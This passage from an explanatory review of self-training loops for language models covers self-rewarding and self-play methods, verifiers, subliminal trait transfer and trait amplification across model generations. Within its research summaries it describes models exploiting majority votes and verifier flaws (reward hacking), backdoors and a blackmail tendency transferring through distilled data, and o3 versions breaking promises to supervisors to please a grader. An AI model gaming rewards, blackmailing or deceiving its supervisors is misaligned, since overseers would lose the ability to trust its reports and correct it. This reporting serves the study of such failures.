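| Agreement with people on which of two replies is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |

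The win rate rose by about five points in both rounds, with no sign of a plateau, and the model became a slightly better judge. However, the replies more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to favour long replies. Yuan and colleagues say length may have contributed to the higher win rate. Their blind comparisons on 50 prompts also favoured the later models, but people can prefer longer answers too. Scores fell on mathematics and science questions with a known right answer.

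The loop also relied on a separate, fixed model to write the new prompts, and the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop training in each round. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would do if it controlled the whole loop itself.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified self-grading loop in which a reply's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. If a round follows this reward fully, with a weight of one, it squares every probability and rescales them to add up to one. A model that starts by giving answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% gives A 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The loop makes the model more consistent, which raises accuracy only on questions where the model already favours the correct answer. If B is correct in this example, the model is wrong 96% of the time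 after three rounds.

One response has been to train the judge as well. In Meta-Rewarding, one model writes the replies, grades them and then grades its own grading. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this method as a remedy for judges that stop improving. Grading the grades can catch careless judgments, but it can't easily catch an error that the model makes in all three roles. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, warns that biases correlate when the generator and the evaluator share weights.

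### Fifteen rounds of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. There is no answer key, so the solver attempts each problem several times and its most common answer counts as correct.

The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts give the most common answer. If a fraction p of the attempts give that answer, the reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for near-duplicate problems. With eight attempts, a problem gets the full reward when four agree and none when all eight do. This keeps the problems hard, but it also favours those where a majority vote is least reliable, since an answer that only half the attempts support may well be wrong.

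Three rounds of self-training raised mathematics scores by 6.49 points, and Huang and colleagues also found gains outside mathematics, such as 3.81 points on general reasoning for Qwen3-8B-Base. Most published loops stop after about three rounds. SPIN ran for four, and self-rewarding training ran for two after its initial finetuning, so their results are weak evidence of what would have happened by round ten.

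In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, using the MATH collection of competition problems. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round four, stayed roughly level for several rounds and began to decline in round nine. Four common warning signs, including text variety and reward spread, fluctuated without revealing the decline.

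Wang and colleagues argue that the loop had run out of new material. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder it found the next round's:

C(t) = average surprise at round t − average surprise at round t − 1

Surprise is the negative log-probability per token, measured by a small model trained only on round t − 1. If the new round repeats the old one, C(t) is close to zero. In the 15-round run, C(t) reached zero in round three, while accuracy peaked in round four and began to fall in round nine. The paper reports the same pattern with five other methods. It proposes stopping when C(t) stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

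That makes C(t) a promising way to detect loops that repeat themselves. But it measures novelty rather than correctness, so it could stay high if a model began to write varied nonsense, as some did in Liu and Han's experiments without a reused seed.

A loop's own scores are even less reliable. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that the solver's reward dropped sharply each time the challenger supplied a new batch of harder questions, although the solver had not suddenly become worse. The reverse error, in which the score rises but the solver has not improved, is more dangerous. If a majority vote decides what is correct, the solver can raise its score by giving the same answer every time. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, reports that researchers who trained a model this way saw its performance improve, then collapse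 suddenly as it learned to exploit the vote.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier lets a loop discard mistakes instead of copying them. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and the next model learns to reproduce the accepted answers. For every 100 attempts, the verifier accepts 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so the next model is right about 69% of the time. If the verifier accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, the next model would be no better than the last. Even a perfect verifier can't help if the model never produces a correct answer.

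Repeating the loop changes the outcome if one kind of wrong answer is especially likely to pass the verifier. In the next example, the verifier accepts half of the correct answers, 5% of ordinary errors and every answer that exploits a flaw in the verifier. At first, only one answer in a thousand exploits the flaw.

| Rounds completed | Correct | Exploits the flaw | Other errors | Accepted by the verifier |
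|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 79.9% | 14% |
| 1 | 71% | 0.7% | 28% | 38% |
| 3 | 96% | 4% | 0.4% | 52% |
| 6 | 76% | 24% | almost 0% | 62% |
| 10 | 16% | 84% | almost 0% | 92% |

For three rounds, the verifier improves accuracy because ordinary errors are common and it rejects most of them. But the exploit doubles relative to correct answers every round, and by round ten it dominates. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so anyone tracking only that rate would think the model was steadily improving. These numbers are invented, but the rise and fall in accuracy resembles that of the 15-round R-Zero run.

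*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that when the verifier is a fixed reward model, training against it almost always raises the score it gives. Quality as people would judge it rises only for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### Repairing the verifier between rounds

Developers can collect new human judgments of the latest model's replies, retrain the reward model on them and optimise again. The new judgments cover the kind of reply that the old reward model scored wrongly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds.

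The researchers replaced the human judges with a seven-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. In each round, this model compared pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model a hundredth of its size learned to predict its choices. The researchers then trained a 410-million-parameter language model against the small reward model. Because they could always check the large model's scores, they knew when a rising score from the small one was false.

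In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. After four rounds of repair, the score stayed positive even at that distance. But most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Two choices made a large difference. The reward model worked best when trained on comparisons from all rounds, not just the newest, so accumulating data helped it as it helps the models in a data loop. Restarting the language model from the same finetuned version in each round was also the most reliable way to train it. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's weights, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model could not undo the damage already in the weights.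 However, restarting means the model must make its gains again in each round, and a longer run might achieve more if it avoided early mistakes.

The study used small models and a source of truth whose judgments stayed consistent. Human judges can share a blind spot with the reward model, in which case new judgments from them would not correct it. But the experiment shows that a loop with a weak verifier can last longer if, unlike in R-Zero, something outside the loop keeps correcting the verifier.

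### Why exact checks last longest

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it by fixed rules, so elegant or confident writing has no effect on the result. Using one would be like setting the acceptance rate of exploits in the table above to zero, so more rounds could not make exploits more common.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies the idea to programming exercises that a model writes for itself. Each exercise involves a short program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. Before an exercise enters the training set, a computer runs the program to get the true output, whereas R-Zero relies on its solver to vote on the answer. The computer also rejects code that fails, is unsafe or gives different results on different runs.

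These checks are exact only about what they test. A program can pass every test case and still fail on an input the tests left out. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of a trivial theorem, or of a statement that doesn't express what its author meant. Developers still need to choose the right tests and statements.

An exact check also doesn't supply new problems to learn from. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied self-play on a coding task and concluded that such loops often level off quickly because they produce more data but not more learnable information. They suggest three remedies: let the roles of proposer, solver and verifier strengthen one another, give the model more parameters and computing time as the material gets harder, and bring in new tasks from outside.

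Arithmetic is unusual because adding a digit always produces a slightly harder problem. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, often fail on sums longer than those they trained on. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) uses a model's own solutions to move it from easier problems to harder ones. A challenger that invents its own problems has no such ready-made sequence, and it may settle on the few types that earn it a reward. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies this narrowing as a separate failure from the collapse of the text itself.

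None of these studies compares an exact check, a trained judge and a majority vote in the same loop over many rounds, so the case for exact checks rests more on the mechanism than on a direct comparison. AlphaZero had a perfect referee and an opponent that always matched its strength, and most uses of language models have neither. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that loops with no outside input degrade, but that practical systems can avoid running without it. How little outside input would be enough remains unknown.

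## Can a trait pass from teacher to student through data that never mentions it?

A teacher's preferences may reach its student even through correct answers, which a verifier would not reject. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a trait from teacher output that has no apparent connection with that trait.

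### Owls in the numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that made it prefer a certain animal, such as the owl, or a certain tree. The teacher then produced data containing only numbers, and another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, trained on it without seeing the prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student then mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite.

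A filter had removed every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), this eliminated 23% to 38% of the replies, and Cloud and colleagues trained every student on 10,000 of the rest. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. When the teacher was misaligned, its student produced harmful replies too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

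Another control tested whether particular numbers acted as a code for the trait. The researchers shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept the numbers but scrambled their order. This sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model. Transfer also mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

### Why copying numbers can copy a preference

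Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. For example, imagine a model with a single weight, w, that writes the number 2w and likes owls with strength 3w. At w = 1, it writes 2 and likes owls with strength 3. If a developer makes the teacher fonder of owls by raising w to 1.1, the teacher writes 2.2. A student that starts at w = 1 and learns to write 2.2 must raise w to 1.1, so its liking for owls rises to 3.3. A different model might write 2w but like owls with strength −3w, so learning to write 2.2 would make it like owls less.

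The argument for a model with many weights is similar. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each output. The student starts from the original weights and takes one small training step to close this gap. Under a squared-error loss, the step changes its weights by

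s = η × JᵀJd

where η is the step size. The dot product of the two changes shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

d · s = η × |Jd|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from a training step that lowered some loss, such as a penalty for not praising owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same.

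The theorem covers only one very small step and doesn't quantify how far the student moves. Jd might be tiny for a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the gap it is trained to close includes every other difference between the two models. In that case, the theorem neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher model's activations, the values a network computes as it processes text. The average shift is a steering vector, which researchers can add to a model's activations or remove from them. When they removed it while the teacher wrote the numbers used as training data, almost nothing transferred to the students. When they added it to a model with no cat prompt, students trained on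 that model's numbers picked up the preference. The students had learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

This suggests why the base model matters. Adding the vector makes a model mention cats, which a filter can catch, but it also changes unrelated output such as digits. Those changes are specific to one model's internals, so a different model can't easily trace them to cats. The account also predicts which traits transfer. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector could not change the model's stated favourite, and none of the four transferred.

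More complicated traits can transfer at least in part. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned from 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary skill that its student lacked. After the student trained on unrelated output from the teacher, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The paper also reports that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, can transfer. Traits can also change during transfer. In tests with 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference sometimes raised a related preference in the student more than the original one.

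### Does the effect depend on how developers train?

Most replications use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many independent directions the change can take. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. If this result holds generally, such transfer would pose little risk to laboratories that train all the weights.

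However, they had used the same learning rate at every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank, and the lowest ranks then transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, the fully trained student also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not work as well as adding new examples. These figures come from whichever learning rate produced the most transfer, so they show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is. Even so, they give reason to doubt that training all the weights prevents transfer.

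The effect also depends on context. Nief and colleagues trained a student from Alibaba's Qwen family with its default system prompt. The student named the wolf as its favourite animal in up to 50% of replies with that prompt, but in only 13% without it, close to the 9% baseline. An evaluator who used a different prompt would have seen almost no effect.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made the most systematic search for exceptions to the same-model rule. They used small open models, mainly versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. Some versions shared the random weights they had before pretraining, some saw the pretraining text in the same order, and some shared neither. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers became more likely to name the animal than every control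 student, and by how much its probability typically rose in those runs:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
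| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore happens, but it is usually weak. Many of the strongest cases in Pythia appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Tang and colleagues found that, in Pythia, the frequency of each number could carry much of the signal. When they drew numbers at random with the teacher's frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo, 5% to 36% remained, so the shuffling result from GPT-4.1 nano doesn't hold for every model.

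The same-model advantage disappeared in on-policy distillation, the method behind DeepSeek-V4, where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some pairs from different model families. The text never mentioned bears, but the student still trained on the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear", which filtering the text cannot remove. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and also excluded animal names from the training loss.

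Ordinary prose can also carry traits between model families. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) collected answers to 20,000 general prompts from a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state positions, then trained a Llama model from Meta on them. A classifier found only four examples that touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on such topics, compared with about 1% before training. This may not be subliminal learning in the strict sense, since Feng and colleagues note that in a similar experiment, later researchers found faint traces of the preference that people and model judges could often recognise. Either way, a developer who relies on a filter can still pass the trait on.

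A teacher can pass on a trait even without supplying any text or probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a hidden trait only scored the student's attempts. The student acquired the trait in some settings, but the researchers could not establish any transfer in others.

### Ten generations of owls

All these experiments stop after one generation. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still listed whether a trait persists over several rounds as a question to investigate. Vo and colleagues tested this the following month, apparently for the first time.

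The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that favoured owls. This copy then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept only those made of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on what was left and wrote the next set of numbers, and so on for ten generations. Only the starting teacher saw the word "owl". They ran three such lineages and asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal.

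The starting teachers named the owl in every reply. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never named it in 300 replies. After the first generation, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would die out or settle at some low level.

When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never named the owl in 180 replies, but their activations were still shifted in the direction of the owl-loving teachers on every question. Adding a student's shift to the original model made that model name the owl in 19% of replies, even without the system prompt. The trait was still present in a form that could affect behaviour, although questions asked without the system prompt did not reveal it.

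The study covers one harmless trait in one model, and the lineages were partly chosen for success. Two of the three starting teachers were picked because most of their output would pass the filter. The filter removed about 98% of the output from other teachers trained the same way with a different random seed, and the lineage from one of them did not pass on the preference. Every generation also restarted from the original weights, so the experiment does not show whether a trait would grow under continual training.

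### What this means for a lineage

A reviewer who read every number in these datasets would find no mention of owls, so reading the data cannot rule out an unwanted trait in a lineage. Whether a dataset is safe also depends on how the student is trained. When Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 sequences in different ways, one came to prefer cats and another barely changed.

Restarting every generation from the same original weights doesn't prevent this transfer either. Discarding the weight changes from earlier training helped to limit overoptimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. But each student then starts from the same weights its teacher started from, which is the condition in the theorem, so the data can restore part of what the restart removed. Under continual training, a student starts from its teacher's trained weights, so it already has the trait. Changing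 to a different base model would weaken transfer through numbers, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest it would weaken transfer much less in on-policy distillation.

Several defences try to find the trait before or during training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to recover a hidden trait from the data by optimising a piece of text. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that a dataset's gradients, the changes to weights or activations that it would push for, correlate with the teacher's steering vector, which might help auditors. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes detecting subliminal learning without labelled examples. Developers can also examine the student after training.

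*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a precaution that keeps the student close to its original state by penalising changes in its output probabilities. But in experiments by Feng and colleagues, penalties on weight changes made transfer stronger, as did a higher β in DPO. They suspect that a constrained student can easily fit the teacher's data by adopting a simple preference.

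Replacing some of the teacher's answers has worked better than deleting them. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Gemini 3 Flash picked up a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test after training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deleting the roleplay prompts, about 5% of the total, had almost no effect, but replacing the teacher's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the behaviour. Conmy found a similar pattern when a model from Google's Gemma family taught one from Nvidia. The student blackmailed in 26% of trials whether or not the roleplay prompts were deleted, and in 8.7% when another model answered them. The method depends on knowing which prompts to replace, and Conmy says the link between roleplay and blackmail was not obvious beforehand.

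## Do values drift or strengthen over many generations?

When Vo and colleagues hid a fondness for owls in lists of numbers used as training data, it faded over ten generations. A trait that shows openly in the training text might last longer. A flattering model writes flattering replies, and a successor that learns from them could become even more flattering. Researchers call this trait amplification. Roe and colleagues searched for it across more traits and training methods than any earlier study. Traits usually persisted or faded, but they often grew when each round of preference training started from the previous round's weights.

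### Seven traits, three kinds of training

Each lineage began with a seed model, which the researchers finetuned on a small set of model-written examples of one trait. They used seven traits:

- mystical, emotional language ("bliss")
- superstitious optimism ("lucky")
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- cynicism about human nature
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares
- misalignment, which here meant reckless financial advice

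In the SFT loops, each model answered open-ended requests for advice, and a fresh copy of the initial model trained on the answers. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked the same way but used free-form documents instead of chat replies, to imitate model-written text that ends up in pretraining data. The model continued a neutral opening, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. The DPO loops treated the latest model's replies as better than the initial model's. The SFT experiments included a 70-billion-parameter model, but all the DPO results come from a 4-billion-parameter model.

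GPT-4o-mini scored every model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if its trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any single cycle from the fourth onward, so the count can include brief spikes as well as lasting growth.

### Imitation usually preserves or weakens a trait

Only 12 of the 270 SDF runs met this definition: five for bliss, five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, each model trained on 30 documents from its predecessor. With 50 documents, the same traits held steady or faded.

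The SFT loops were just as sensitive. The lucky trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40 replies. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made the outcome more stable but did not produce growth. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each model trained on 250 or 1,000 replies, and with enough seed examples it lasted for at least 20 cycles. Roe and colleagues therefore call the process "mostly idempotent", a mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

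The researchers also reran SFT settings in which traits had grown, changing only the random numbers. With the original seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they retrained the seed model as well, the trait grew in one of 170 runs.

That last figure may understate how common growth is. For hopelessness, the seed model was at the 5-point level with 14 seed examples, at the 40-point level with 16, and above 80 with 18. A retrained seed model could easily fail to acquire the trait at all, and later generations then had nothing to amplify.

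### Why preference training can compound

Under continual DPO, bliss and lucky grew strongly across a wide range of settings and reached an extreme level in some runs. Cynicism grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all.

The mathematics of the self-play method SPIN helps to explain the growth. DPO raises a reply's probability according to how much more often it appears among the chosen replies than among the rejected ones. Here, that is how much more often the latest model writes it than the initial model does, so ideal training would change each probability according to

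new p ∝ p × (p / p_initial)^(1/β)

Suppose the initial model gives a lucky reply 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the seed model has twice those odds. With β set to 1 for easy arithmetic, each round squares the multiplier:

| Model | Odds relative to the initial model | Share of lucky replies |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2 times | 18% |
| After one more round | 4 times | 31% |
| After two | 16 times | 64% |
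| After three | 256 times | 97% |

Unlike SPIN's fixed dataset, the target here moves with the model, so nothing stops the growth until almost every reply is lucky.

If each round instead restarts from the initial model, the formula becomes

new p ∝ p_initial × (p / p_initial)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the share stays at 18% in every round. Similarly, Roe and colleagues found that growth mostly vanished when they reinitialised the model.

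However, they used β values between 0.025 and 0.4, where even the second formula predicts growth if training runs to its ideal end point. Their training stopped far short of that point because each model in the main experiments saw only 40 to 160 pairs, once each. The only reinitialised setup that produced growth used a larger dataset and a constant learning rate, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Reinitialisation may therefore offer less protection when each round involves much more training.

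Traits grew reliably when training combined cumulative weights with a preference in which the rejected replies always came from an earlier model, whether that was the initial model or the one from two rounds back. Continual training alone did not cause the growth. The researchers found no clear case of it when they ran SDF continually on the same four-billion-parameter model. In SFT reruns with the original seed model, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 continual runs and 20 of 30 reinitialised ones.

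This setup imitates a company whose users always prefer the newest model's replies. Real preferences are less consistent, but users may well keep rewarding agreeable answers, so Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a plausible candidate to strengthen over generations. Restarting from the initial model between rounds is the best-supported defence in their experiments. They doubt that companies could accept it, because it would stop improvements from accumulating.

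### Does a growing trait ruin the model first?

Amplified models often became useless. One lucky lineage reached nearly the maximum trait score by producing little except emojis, and hopeless models apologised over and over. A developer would notice such failures without testing for the trait. Roe and colleagues describe this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent.

The deterrent was weaker under continual DPO. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter. The effective number of plausible next words at first rose along with the trait, so the models were expressing the trait in more varied ways instead of repeating one phrase.

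In some SFT runs too, the amplified models became more sycophantic but stayed fluent. Their praise became repetitive, and they applauded users who planned to stop taking medication or replace surgery with essential oils. Monitoring coherence may therefore give little warning of sycophancy, the trait that users are most likely to reward.

All these scores come from a noisy grader and a dozen questions per trait, and the models and datasets were small by industry standards. The researchers chose extreme seed examples because more realistic setups had produced no amplification, which makes it more reassuring that traits grew in few runs. It remains uncertain whether the same would hold in training that combines many models, millions of examples and several rounds of RL.

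### The pull of a model's existing habits

Cognitive scientists have long studied iterated learning, in which each person learns a language or custom from the previous learner. No one sees enough examples to copy it exactly, so each learner fills the gaps with prior expectations. Over many generations, these expectations can shape the language or custom more than the first teacher's lessons do.

Suppose a model can have one of two habits, writing warm replies 70% of the time or 30% of the time. Before training, a student model gives the warmer habit a probability of 80%. Its teacher has the cooler habit. The student sees some of the teacher's replies, updates this probability by Bayes' rule, and adopts one of the two habits at random, using the updated probabilities. It then teaches the next student, which also starts at 80%.

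| Replies seen by each student | Chance of the warmer habit after one generation | After ten generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 25% | 78% | 80% |

More data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If each student instead adopts whichever habit seems more probable, a single reply can never outweigh the initial 80% expectation of the warmer habit, so every later model has that habit.

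Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They proved that, in a Bayesian model of learning, repeated training amplifies the biases in a learner's prior. They then tested this prediction in a DPO experiment on reply-length bias.

The theory can account for both this and the fading traits in the SFT and SDF loops, although the two seem to conflict. Those loops restarted from the initial model, which had little tendency towards mysticism or superstition, so each restart worked against the seeded trait. Larger samples reduced this effect, and the trait lasted longer. A tendency that the initial model already has should not fade in the same way, because each restart brings it back.

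Political bias in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is a possible example. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a synthetic version of each article, the next model trained on those versions, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier, trained on other articles from the same collection, measured the political leaning of the output.

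Before any finetuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning and 47.9% centrist, so very few were left-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share then climbed to 67.6% by the sixth generation of synthetic training and levelled off.

A balanced model would have had a right-leaning share of about 33%. GPT-2 was already 39% of the way from balance to that peak before any finetuning, and the human articles brought it to 59% of the way. The loop itself added about 14 percentage points. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically instead of sampling at random. Like the beam search in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, this leaves out less likely wording, so the right-leaning share might have grown more slowly with ordinary sampling.

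They also tested whether preventing model collapse would stop the bias from growing. One strategy, which they call Preservation, limited both collapse and bias growth when the lineage started from balanced articles. When the lineage started from centrist articles alone, text quality held up but the bias still grew.

A newer paper, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), directly compared reinitialised and continual training. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. Over five further rounds, each model trained only on biographies the previous one had written. In half the lineages, the models completed the openings of human biographies, and in the others they wrote new ones after seeing three human examples.

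The researchers then asked each model to identify people's professions from real biographies. The bias score in the table measures how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession. The last column gives the final score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the starting model scored 42.1.

| Training and source of text | Bias at start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | MMLU at round 5 |
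|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinitialised, human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Reinitialised, human examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Continual, human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Continual, human examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Bias rose in all four lineages after one round, when general knowledge had barely changed. This supports the paper's main warning that bias can worsen before the usual signs of collapse appear. After the first round, bias grew much less regularly. In the last lineage, the bias score returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model did no better on MMLU than random guessing, so the drop is poor evidence that it had become fairer.

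Reinitialisation did not prevent the increase. Continual training ended with more bias than reinitialisation when the models completed human openings, and with less when they worked from examples. The bias was present from the start, as the theory would require. The original Qwen model scored 10.3, and training on human biographies raised this to 13.2 before the models were trained on any synthetic text.

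### How values shift within one training run

Experiments on a single training run can show which stages change a model's values most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved versions of Llama and Qwen models throughout post-training. They asked each version 550 questions on subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate change, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer's stance as supportive, opposed or neutral.

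SFT changed these stances quickly. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, made it 15 points more supportive of immigration. These shifts matched the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. A new model can thus pick up an older model's way of answering political questions from data that developers collected for general usefulness.

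Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed values much less. The paper describes the changes as minimal, but some were substantial. On climate change, one method increased support by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small changes to the data, where the chosen and rejected replies often differ in style but take similar positions.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of paired replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When DPO rewarded support for immigration, which the model already favoured, support rose by 53 points, but rewarding opposition moved the model only part of the way towards it. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises distance from the original model, hardly changed either stance.

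In Roe and colleagues' continual DPO experiments, one side of every preference pair came from a model with more of the trait. The trait would probably grow more slowly with ordinary preference data, unless the people or models choosing the replies consistently favoured one side.

Reinforcement learning can also change whose wishes a model follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. It examined whether the model did what its developers intended or what it thought its grader would reward, two aims that usually lead to the same behaviour.

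The researchers separated them by finetuning copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then worked on a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but was tempted to use it anyway.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
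|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 points and the late version's by 78. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as whether code has single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and fictional EU laws. Their choices in conflicts between those other parties changed much less, so they had not just become more responsive to every instruction in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

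This is strong evidence that a tendency can grow within a run, but the growth came from repeated reward rather than from training on an earlier model's replies. It still matters for a lineage, because a developer who uses the late version as a teacher or starting point for further training would be using a model with more of this tendency than the early version had.

### Do newer releases become safer?

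Comparisons of released models cover the large systems that controlled experiments leave out. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied four generations of Google's open Gemma models. A program evolved a varied set of attacks on each model, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4.

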